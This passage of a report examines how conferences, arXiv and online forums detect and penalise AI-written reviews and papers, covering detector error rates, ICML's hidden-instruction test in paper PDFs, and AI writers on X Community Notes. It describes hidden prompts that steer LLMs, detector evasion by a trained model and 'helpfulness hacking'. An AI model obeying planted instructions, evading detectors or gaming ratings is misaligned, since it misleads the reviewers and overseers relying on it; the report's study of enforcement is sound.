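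*Sem-Detect* acknowledges that its method may stop working once LLMs have original ideas about papers. Deliberate evasion is a more immediate problem. Li and colleagues trained a small LLM against detectors, and about half of its reviews got past the final version of PeerReveal, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews. They say detection shouldn't be the sole evidence of an individual's misconduct.

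### ICLR: a flag as a reason to look

ICLR 2026 alerted area chairs to a review only when both of the conference's detectors flagged it as entirely LLM-generated. ICLR asked the chairs to treat an alert as one sign of low quality, much as they would a very short review. It did not want to penalize reviewers whose judgements were reasonable just because an LLM had helped with the writing.

In its November 2025 announcement, *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR applied the same principle to papers. It would act on a flagged paper only if a chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. It could also reject papers by reviewers who posted very poor reviews with such faults. An invented reference is much better evidence than a detector score, because anyone can check whether the source exists and the accused can answer by producing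 it. But ICLR's automated reference checker made many mistakes, so at least three people examined every paper it flagged.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, but it is hard to say by how much. If Pangram and GPTZero made unrelated mistakes on polished reviews, both would flag only 0.031 × 0.034, or about 0.1%, which is 21 of 20,000. If they made the same mistakes, the number would be 620. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because in Saha and colleagues' test both tools made the fewest errors on reviews polished by GPT-5 and the most on those polished by Qwen. (ICLR hasn't said which two detectors it used.)

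Requiring two detectors to agree also lets more AI text through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 108 of them human, so the requirement would have dropped 22% of Pangram's flags. Nobody knows how many of those 108 articles were in fact AI-generated.

### NeurIPS: a flag as grounds for rejection

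The 2026 position-paper track of NeurIPS went further. It required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes, and to state how they had used it. In June, the chairs announced that they were desk-rejecting 178 submissions (18.4%) without a decision on their merits. They asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The *NeurIPS Newsletter – June 2026* gives the same figures.

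The chairs' main technical worry was the length of text that Pangram analysed at a time. Pangram might flag a usual window of 250 to 350 words because of a few AI-written sentences, so a paper could score 100% without breaking the rules. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give Pangram less text to judge. The chairs tested different window lengths on ten papers that ChatGPT had written. With the usual windows, every paper scored 100%. The average score fell to 91% with windows of about 100 words and to 62% with windows of about 50. The chairs chose 100 words, which cut the share of submissions scoring 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%.

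They then set three rules for rejecting papers without appeal. Under the first, they rejected 77 papers solely for scoring at least 90%. Under the second, they rejected 79 more that scored at least 80% and had an author with either another desk-rejected paper or several solo-authored submissions, at least one of them above that threshold. Under the third, they rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it. An author whose natural style misleads Pangram could lose several papers at once under the second rule.

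Saha and colleagues explain why such errors should be rare. Their 3% false-flag rate for polished text applies to a single 100-word window, and a 9,000-word paper has about 90 of these. At that rate, Pangram would falsely flag about three windows, far fewer than half. This reasoning assumes that the errors are independent. One person's style runs through a whole paper, so the errors may occur together, and Saha and colleagues had no data on whether they do.

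In the chairs' own checks, Pangram scored all 159 papers from a 2022 conference below 50%, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1.9%. The chairs also had an LLM edit passages from ten of those papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but with only ten trials, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Authors who could appeal had about two weeks, until 15 June. They had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after they used AI, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs said they would also consider equivalent evidence. They put the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community shouldn't have to sort responsible AI use from the rest. This is hard on authors who followed the rules but kept no drafts. The chairs' statement predates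 the deadline, and NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals.

A detector can correctly identify AI-written text and still lead to a bad decision. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a conference where 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but use AI to write them up. An almost perfect detector flags the last two groups, so only two-thirds of the flagged papers come from authors who left much of the thinking to AI. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, rejecting flagged papers makes sense only when that share exceeds 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds, so this conference is exactly at the threshold. If the last group grows to 25% and the first shrinks to 35%, the share falls to 62%, and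 the conference shouldn't reject papers based on the flag alone.

The NeurIPS chairs could reply that their rule was about the writing, so authors who had AI write up their own ideas broke it too. ICLR cared more about the judgement behind a review, which a detector can't measure, but it also needed much less accuracy from the detector. If a wrong flag takes a chair a few minutes to check and is only a tenth as bad as missing a worthless review, Jessica's formula gives a threshold of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. Flags are then worth following up even if nine in ten are wrong.

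## Enforcing a ban on AI-written reviews

The NeurIPS position-paper track rejected papers partly because of a detector's score. In the same year, ICML enforced a ban on LLM use by thousands of reviewers. To get evidence that didn't depend on writing style, it hid instructions in the papers it sent them. It caught 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers.

### Two policies at one conference

ICML 2025 had banned reviewers from using LLMs. In November 2025, the organisers of the 2026 conference asked 500 past reviewers what should replace that rule. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74 of them compared a complete ban with limited use. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use, while about half would insist on the ban for their own papers. The organisers decided that any single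 rule would alienate much of the community, so they adopted both policies.

Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use an LLM except incidentally, through a search engine or grammar checker. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarise the paper, assess it or suggest questions for the authors. The permissive policy also restricted them to LLM services that don't train on user input, though the organisers admitted they couldn't realistically enforce this.

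Authors then said whether they required the ban for their paper, and reviewers said which policy they preferred. An author who required the ban had to be willing to review under it. Authors required it for 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Only 16% of reviewers preferred the ban, but another 50% would accept either policy, so ICML could place about 63% of its reviewers under the ban. It assigned each reviewer one policy for all their papers and displayed a reminder on each paper. According to the organisers, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban. This matters for judging the penalties, because the people ICML punished had accepted the rule they broke.

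### The hidden-instruction test

For each paper, ICML drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. It then added hidden instructions to the PDF for any LLM reading the paper to include both phrases in its review. A program later searched each review for that paper's two phrases. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline.

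The test is based on Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who worked out how to limit the chance of a false accusation without assuming anything about how people write. Their argument relies on the organisers choosing the phrases at random. Suppose they draw one phrase per paper from a list of N, and a person writes a review that happens to contain k phrases from the list. The chance that the drawn phrase is one of them is k / N, whichever phrases the reviewer used. Across many reviews, the chance of even one false match is at most the sum of the separate chances:

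(k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …) / N.

One phrase per paper would not have been enough for ICML. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban contained a single phrase from the list by coincidence, the limit would be 53,000 / 170,000, or 31%. Drawing two phrases makes a coincidence much less likely, because the list contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review with eight phrases from the list contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If every review had that many, the limit would be

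53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 1 in 10,000.

ICML gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for the chance that it wrongly flagged even one of these reviews. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag, on average, about five of 53,000 human-written reviews.

A few reviews that contain many of the listed phrases could still spoil the calculation. Rao and colleagues' method sets aside such reviews, or the most common phrases, until the total is low enough. It does this before anyone looks up which phrases belong to which paper, so the choice can't favour or harm a particular reviewer. They found no false positives when they applied their tests to more than 10,000 reviews of papers without hidden instructions.

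The calculation accounts only for matches that occur by chance. A match could have other innocent causes, such as a reviewer noticing the hidden text and quoting it in a complaint, so a person read every flagged review before ICML acted.

A confirmed match shows that an LLM was given the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review, but not who made the judgements. That didn't matter under the conservative policy, because any LLM use broke the rule. The same test flagged nearly 1,000 of the 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy (about 2.9%), and ICML took no action on them. Those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text, so the phrases alone couldn't prove a violation. A complete ban is therefore easier to enforce fairly with this kind of evidence than partial permission.

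The test catches only careless use, as ICML acknowledged when it announced the results.

### What ICML did to the people it caught

ICML confirmed that 506 reviewers had used an LLM in 795 flagged reviews, and it deleted those reviews. It removed 51 of the reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews because they had used an LLM in more than half of them.

ICML also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for which 398 of the 506 reviewers were the reciprocal reviewers. ICML at first said that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers for these papers, but corrected this on 26 March. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so they had no paper that could be rejected under this rule.

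The penalty therefore depended more on a reviewer's circumstances than on how often they broke the ban. A reviewer who used an LLM for one of six reviews could lose a year's work, while one who used it for all six might lose only the reviews. ICML said it wasn't judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

Enforcement also affected other people. Some area chairs needed replacement reviewers, and some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so that reviewing work was wasted. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao mentions one such paper among those they were assigned.

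### How many reviewers ignored the ban

In the anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already punished, so if that rate holds for all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,500 broke it without being caught. Adding the 506 the test caught would bring the total to about 3,000, which means the test caught about one in six.

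This figure probably overstates how well the test works. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented among the respondents. Correcting for that barely changed the result (23.3%), but respondents may also have been more conscientious in other ways, or reluctant to admit breaking the ban.

Dudík also reports that Pangram classed 52% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. If 48% of the 53,000 reviews involved an LLM, the hidden instructions exposed 3% of about 25,000 such reviews. But Pangram's "mixed" label is less reliable than its "AI-generated" label, and some of these reviewers may only have used a grammar checker, which the ban allowed. The true catch rate could be between these two estimates or outside them.

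Many of those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use said they had too much to review, too little time, or no clear idea of what was allowed. ICML had aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and allowed no reduced loads. Uncertainty about the rules was a bigger problem under the permissive policy. There, 41% of reviewers had used an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither explicitly allowed nor forbade. A further 15% had asked an LLM to identify strengths or weaknesses, which the policy clearly forbade.

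The ban raised the share of human-written reviews, although many people ignored it. ICML randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who accepted either one. Among these reviewers, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

### The randomised trial

ICML assigned some papers and reviewers at random to see whether the choice of policy affected the reviews. Dudík and co-authors, including other organisers responsible for the policies, reported the results in September 2026.

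The first comparison was between papers. ICML took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy, moved a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative policy, and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. Papers in the permissive group could still have some reviewers who were under the ban, which weakens the contrast between the groups.

The second comparison was between reviewers of the same paper. ICML randomly assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, then looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Differences between papers therefore can't affect the comparison, though willing reviewers aren't typical of all reviewers.

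| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in the comparison between papers and 199 characters longer in the comparison between reviewers. Scores and confidence were almost identical in both comparisons.

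It would be easy to conclude that LLM use does no harm to reviewing. The trial doesn't show this, because it compared two rules, and many people under each rule were doing the same thing. The permissive policy changed how only about 13 in 100 reviews were written, going by Pangram's figures. Suppose LLM help raised the score in each of those 13 reviews by half a point. The average over all 100 would rise by only 0.065 points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so it can't rule out an effect of that size. (This assumes that the policy affected scores only through those 13 reviews.)

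Similar acceptance rates also don't mean that ICML accepted the right papers. Two groups of reviewers could each approve 27% of papers and make different numbers of mistakes. To detect this difference, someone would have to check whether the criticisms were correct or follow the papers for several years.

The trial used area chairs' ratings to measure review quality. In the comparison between papers, the chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In the comparison between reviewers, there was no difference. Length may explain part of the small advantage in the first comparison. Each additional 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference between the policies to 0.04. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that evaluators preferred reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful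 information.

Area chairs oversee many papers and can't verify every objection, so a fluent, well-organised review may impress them even if it gets the method wrong. An author who has to answer that review would rate it much lower. The trial gives organisers no reason to expect a ban to improve decisions, but it provides little evidence about how many wrong objections authors received.

Scores also don't measure harms unrelated to accuracy, such as broken promises to authors. For 7,041 papers, authors had asked that nobody show their unpublished work to an LLM, and ICML had promised to respect this. A reviewer who uploaded one of those papers broke that promise, even if the resulting review was excellent.

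### Objections to hidden instructions

NeurIPS adopted a similar test later in 2026, after ICML's integrity chair, Nihar Shah, shared the method. Some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that trapping reviewers on the assumption of bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Reviewers are volunteers, and honest ones may resent being tested.

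Shah replies that researchers gave the ICML test "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving pasted AI reviews. ICML's organisers also present the penalties as a way to protect trust. Authors who had asked for a review without LLMs had to trust their reviewers, and reviewers broke that trust in 795 reviews. Even with the wider community's support, the method might drive away good reviewers. One critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicts that the penalties will "only demotivate all the reviewers," who will avoid the ban in future by choosing the permissive policy. If many did so, ICML would struggle to find reviewers for authors who want the ban.

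Auer also described a more concrete harm. When he found hidden text in a NeurIPS paper, he assumed the authors had planted it to influence AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. His mistake was reasonable, because some authors do plant such text, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* makes it grounds for rejecting everything they have submitted. The NeurIPS committee says it replies to reviewers who notice the text and tells them not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer who lowers the score without reporting the text may never learn that the conference inserted it. Organisers could tell every reviewer in advance that papers may contain the conference's own hidden text, and ask them to report anything suspicious instead of acting on it.

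The choice of phrases also affects how often people are wrongly flagged. The NeurIPS phrases quoted by The Transmitter include "The claims of the paper", which many people might write unprompted. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. Rao and colleagues' limit on false positives applies only when organisers draw phrases at random from a long list. If a conference used a few ordinary phrases everywhere, a person who habitually wrote one of them could be flagged repeatedly. NeurIPS said it couldn't discuss the details without making the test less effective, so outsiders can't tell whether its test has the same statistical protection as ICML's.

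In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), an essay for the Theory of Computing Report, Ben Recht calls the whole exercise a "sting operation" in defence of a reviewing system that everyone knows is failing. Recht also objects that it was built on a survey that 15% of recipients answered, and argues that reviewers hand their work to an LLM because the system overloads them with papers and more rules make reviewing more mechanical. ICML later asked 16,824 reviewers for their actual preferences and used those, which weakens the complaint about the survey. The complaint about workload is harder to answer, because reviewers who broke the rules gave the same reason.

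Survey respondents who doubted that any policy was enforceable disagreed about what to do. Some thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others said unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors," and wanted organisers to judge reviews regardless of the tools used. A third proposal was for conferences to provide their own LLM and log what reviewers asked it. The log would show who requested a list of weaknesses, but reviewers could still use another LLM.

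### Should co-authors lose their papers?

The most morally questionable part of ICML's penalty is that it punished people who hadn't broken any rule. If the 497 rejected papers had five authors each, as many as 2,000 co-authors lost a submission because of someone else's review.

ICML's rules had warned authors that if a reviewer neglects their duties or violates the LLM policy, every paper on which they are an author may be rejected, regardless of merit. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that these "cascading" rejections are meant to get group leaders, who put their names on many papers, to supervise the people they work with. Authors may also lose all their other submissions if one of their papers contains a hidden prompt or careless AI text, even if they didn't know about it.

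This reasoning works better for papers than for reviews. A co-author can read a paper before submitting it and refuse to sign. They can't do the same with a colleague's reviews, because ICML requires reviewers to keep everything about the papers confidential. A professor could remind a student of the policy but couldn't properly check whether the student had followed it.

A better argument is based on reciprocity. Each paper needs several reviews, and its authors nominate someone to review other papers in return. If that person submits LLM output after agreeing not to, the team hasn't done its share of the reviewing. Even so, ICML could have asked the team for a replacement reviewer at short notice and barred the offender from submitting the following year. That would have spared the co-authors, but it would have been more work for the organisers and probably a weaker deterrent.

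A fair hearing matters particularly to co-authors, but ICML's announcement and *Peer-review Ethics* describe no appeal. An appeal can raise questions such as whether the reviewer knew which policy applied, even if the organisers could argue that coincidence was practically impossible and that a person had read every review. In the later survey, almost 10% of reviewers were unsure which policy they had been assigned. Some may have forgotten in the intervening two months or preferred not to say, but a few could have had a genuine excuse. The finding can also affect a reviewer beyond ICML, which keeps the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give them to other conferences or journals that ask.

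### arXiv's penalty for unchecked output

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for failing to check an LLM's output, not for using an LLM. The announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, was quoted by 404 Media. It said the penalty applies if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation." Examples include a reference to a paper that doesn't exist and a comment left behind by the LLM, such as an offer to revise a summary or a reminder to replace a table's invented numbers with real ones.

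arXiv uses a detection program and complaints from readers to find suspect papers. A detector score doesn't meet its standard of proof. Moderators must flag and verify the evidence, section chairs must confirm it, according to daily.dev, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, according to TechSpot.

The ban lasts a year. Dietterich said that afterwards arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. This could be worse than the ban itself, because preprints are meant to make results public before peer review. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement after the year, and in some cases arXiv will ask for work that has passed peer review. After three such submissions, it typically lifts the condition.

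According to Research Information, arXiv's code of conduct also makes everyone who signs a paper answerable for all its contents. This is easier to defend than ICML's rule, because any co-author could have read the paper and looked up its references. arXiv makes sensible exceptions. It doesn't hold people jointly responsible if their names were added without their consent, and if someone posts a paper for a collaboration of thousands without permission, it leaves the collaboration to find and punish that person.

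The venues that imposed penalties in 2026 required quite different evidence:

| Venue | Evidence required | Who checks it | Penalty | Chance to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviews | Both of the paper's random phrases in a review written under the ban | A person reads each flagged review | Deleted reviews and rejected papers | None described |
| NeurIPS position papers | A high detector score, in some cases with other signs | The track's chairs | Rejected paper | Only for papers in a middle group |
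| arXiv papers | Proof that authors didn't check LLM output | A moderator and a section chair | One-year ban, sometimes with later conditions | Before the ban is final |

ICML had the best statistical evidence, but it showed only that someone had used an LLM. arXiv, like ICLR, looks for faults that would matter however the authors wrote the paper. ICML did the same alongside its ban, since invented content in a review could bring disciplinary action under either policy.

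People can still dispute what counts as "incontrovertible." A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a clear case, but a reference to a real paper with the wrong year and a garbled title could come from a typing mistake or a faulty reference manager. ICLR's experience with its reference checker suggests that people have to look at each case.

### Enforcing the penalty at scale

Enforcing a ban takes time, and arXiv has a great many papers. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson points to a study by Zhao and colleagues, who found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. They estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Richardson asks whether arXiv intends to ban all their authors,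 since its staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals.

Suppose there are 5,000 such papers a year. If a moderator and a section chair together spend 30 minutes on each, and one author in ten appeals, with each appeal taking another three hours, arXiv needs 2,500 hours for the initial decisions and 1,500 for the appeals. The total of 4,000 hours a year is about two full-time jobs, for an organisation that already relies on volunteers. If arXiv pursued only one case in 20, the work would fall to 200 hours, but an author with an invented reference would have only a 5% chance of a ban. Richardson also argues, without numbers, that selective enforcement saves staff time but gives careless authors little reason to change.

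In the same article, Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomes the ban because the field has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. A one-year ban could deter a paper mill that depends on posting regularly, even if arXiv catches only some of its papers. But the mill could get around the ban by putting new names on its next manuscripts, which is one reason the endorsement rule matters.

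arXiv can enforce the per-author submission limit it tightened in October without finding misconduct or proving how a paper was written. Each author may now submit two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). Dietterich told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, notes that a rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit. An author who submits two careless papers must wait until the next month to try again. The limit also applies to productive authors who check every reference.

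## Giving trusted contributors more weight

A reputation system gives people more freedom or influence if their earlier contributions were good, unlike arXiv's submission limit, which is the same for every author. Such a system saves moderators time if past conduct predicts future conduct and a good record is hard to fake.

### How a record becomes influence

Accounts that have earned the trust of PubPeer's moderators can post without a check. LessWrong's moderators look over newcomers' first contributions, and the site gives more weight to votes from members with more karma. Public records, such as those on ORCID, let an editor see what someone has reviewed before. Under arXiv's endorsement rule, an established author can vouch for a newcomer.

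Weighted votes make it harder to win an argument with a crowd of new accounts. Suppose a forum gives each member one vote per 100 points of karma. Someone with 1,000 points gets ten votes whether they keep the points in one account or split them evenly over ten. But a veteran with 50,000 points can outvote 499 members who have 100 each. To prevent this, the forum could make votes grow more slowly than karma, for example by giving each account as many votes as its karma has digits. Someone with 1,000 points would then have four votes with one account but 30 with ten accounts of 100 points each, so the forum would also need to limit the number of accounts per person.

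### Why honest newcomers pay for free names

A bad reputation only punishes people who can't drop it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to other groups and told new stories. Groups deceived this way became suspicious of everyone who joined, which put off some honest newcomers.

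Friedman and Resnick use a simple game to show that this suspicion is hard to avoid. In each round, members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, that member gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. After each round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers take their places.

With permanent names, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and this threat keeps everyone honest apart from occasional mistakes. With free names, a cheat can come back looking like any other newcomer. The threat then works only if newcomers do worse than established members. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans who sometimes cheat them. In a large group with few mistakes, a veteran has to cheat a newcomer with probability

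q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)),

and the group loses a share α / (2 − α) of what it would earn if everyone always cooperated. If a tenth of the members are new in each round, q is 58% and the loss is about 5%. If a fifth are new, the figures rise to 69% and 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better while names are free. Honest newcomers bear the cost because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

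On a research forum, the dues might be a wait for approval or a vote that counts for little. Suppose someone wants to use a trusted account for an abuse that will ruin its name, such as a fabricated attack on a rival's paper. Rebuilding the same standing under a new name takes n accepted comments, at t hours each. If the attack is worth G hours of work to them, abandoning the name pays when

G > n × t.

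If a forum requires ten comments to earn a reputation and each takes two hours, replacing a lost reputation takes 20 hours. Someone who thinks an attack is worth eight hours of work won't sacrifice their reputation for it. But if an LLM cuts the time per comment to five minutes, replacing the reputation takes only 50 minutes and the attack is worthwhile. The forum could bring the time back up to 20 hours by requiring 240 comments, but an honest newcomer who writes their own would then need 480 hours.

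Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers to entry fees. Like the personhood credentials described earlier, these give each person one anonymous name per community, so the forum can trust newcomers from the start.

### What probation can still ask for

Passing a probation based on the number or fluency of comments no longer proves much, because AI can write them. AI can't shorten a three-month waiting period, but someone can open 50 accounts on the same day and wait three months for all of them at once. A waiting period therefore works only if the forum also limits how many accounts each person can open.

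A better requirement is that a newcomer make, say, three criticisms that the paper's author or a moderator confirms. An AI may well meet this requirement, but the forum would still gain three correct criticisms. The drawback is the time experts spend checking. If 100 newcomers a month each submit three criticisms, and each criticism takes an hour to check, the forum needs 300 hours of expert time a month.

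Ratings from established members take less effort to collect, and they stay scarce as long as only people can rate. If AI accounts can also vote, one operator can use them to write comments and give those comments karma.

### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on ratings of this kind. Contributors propose short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the rating model. A rating r is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts user u's rating of note n as

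r = μ + h + i + f × g.

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, and h is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The program calculates the user's viewpoint f and the note's slant g from past ratings, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, i, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X shows the note if i is at least 0.4 and classifies it as not helpful if i is below −0.05.

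Suppose μ is 0.3, h is 0 for everyone, and the raters belong to two camps with f = −1 and f = 1. The first camp gives note A a 1 and the second gives it a 0. These ratings fit i = 0.2 and g = −0.5, so X doesn't show the note. Both camps give note B an average of 0.8, which fits i = 0.5 and g = 0, so X shows it. If 90 of the 100 raters belong to the first camp, note A has the higher plain average (0.9 against 0.8), but its i is still 0.2. A large group of like-minded voters therefore can't push a note through on its own. (The real calculation also pulls i towards zero when a note has few ratings, and a note generally needs at least ten to appear.)

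Raters who coordinate can still pretend to hold opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates that they could have raised as many as 10.7% of lower-quality notes above the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, and says X has since added countermeasures.

A more basic problem is that opponents may not agree on something even when it is true. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it identified about the US midterm elections carried no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim of ballot rigging that officials and fact-checkers had disputed. People and AI programs both wrote notes on it, but none were published. A research forum could similarly fail to recognize a sound criticism of a method that one school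 of researchers depends on.

Since September 2022, X has also required contributors to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. They conclude that the rule led people to predict the majority's view instead of giving their own. Other changes may also have affected how people rated. For example, X began showing notes directly beneath posts in November 2022, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. But long-standing raters shifted more than new ones, which fits the idea that they were adapting to the rule.

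Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight raters by consistency. If one person's ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.2 and another's by 0.4, the first person's ratings would count four times as much, even if that person usually disagreed with the majority. This protects human dissenters, but an AI account can easily be consistent, so the method is safe only if the raters are people.

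### AI writers on Community Notes

In September 2025, X began to let AI programs write notes, which it labels as AI-generated, while people still do the rating. New AI writers go through a probation, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X's parent company. Each new writer submits 50 notes, and software checks that the links work, the tone isn't abusive and the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began, 32 went on to publish notes for rating. The automated probation was evidently not much of an obstacle, since only five of the other 33 failed the quality checks. The rest gave up or never used their right to publish.

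Human ratings then determine how much each program may write. X calculates a hit rate:

(helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all rated and unrated notes.

The hit rate leaves out recent notes that few people have seen. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. If raters reject at least eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit drops to two a day.

AI writers quickly built strong records. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that within eleven weeks, the most prolific contributor was a program that had published 1,143 notes. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review attributed 5 to 10% of each day's visible notes to eight AI accounts. By May 2026, the publication Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52%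 by itself.

AI-written notes on X did well with raters. The R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. The AI programs may have picked easier posts, so Li and Bakker (2026) compared notes on the same posts in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, using 1,614 notes by their own AI writer and 1,332 by humans. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters on the right, but AI notes had a higher share of "helpful" ratings in every group.

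Even so, X showed only 13.1% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Their program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowered their scores. Any forum that ranks comments by votes will tend to favour early ones in the same way, which should normally help AI because it can write a comment in minutes. The Community Writer now has the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both propose one.

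None of these comparisons measured whether the notes were true. The proposal behind the system, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a program learns to write notes that raters like but that aren't accurate. The Community Writer uses models trained on past ratings to write notes and to predict which will succeed. An earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues offers some reassurance, as it found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes dealt with claims that raters could look up, and few readers can check a technical critique so easily.

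Accurate notes can also waste people's time. For half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, raters gave the reason that the post didn't need a note. One program, for instance, correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, but the post was a joke. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on ratings of this kind. A research forum should expect similar comments from AI, such as a correct remark that a paper tests only one dataset, even though the authors explain why they chose it.

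Miller and colleagues treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. The Community Writer deletes a note if early ratings suggest it will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It produced 52% of visible notes using 22% of all ratings. Deleted notes still count toward its hit rate. Forums should count deleted critiques too, because otherwise an AI could post 100, delete the 80 that readers disliked and keep an excellent record.

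X's program has added a lot of useful work. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in a year, and human contributors wrote about as many notes as before, at least until March. But DiResta says that X itself runs the six AI accounts that now dominate the system. People still choose which notes appear, but largely from what X's program proposes. A forum that admits AI critics should publish who operates its most active accounts.

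Finding enough raters would also be hard. The R Street Institute assumes that rating a note takes a minute and a half, so ten ratings for each of 300 notes would take 75 hours. If judging a technical critique takes half an hour, the same number of ratings would take 1,500 hours.

### What a famous name adds to a score

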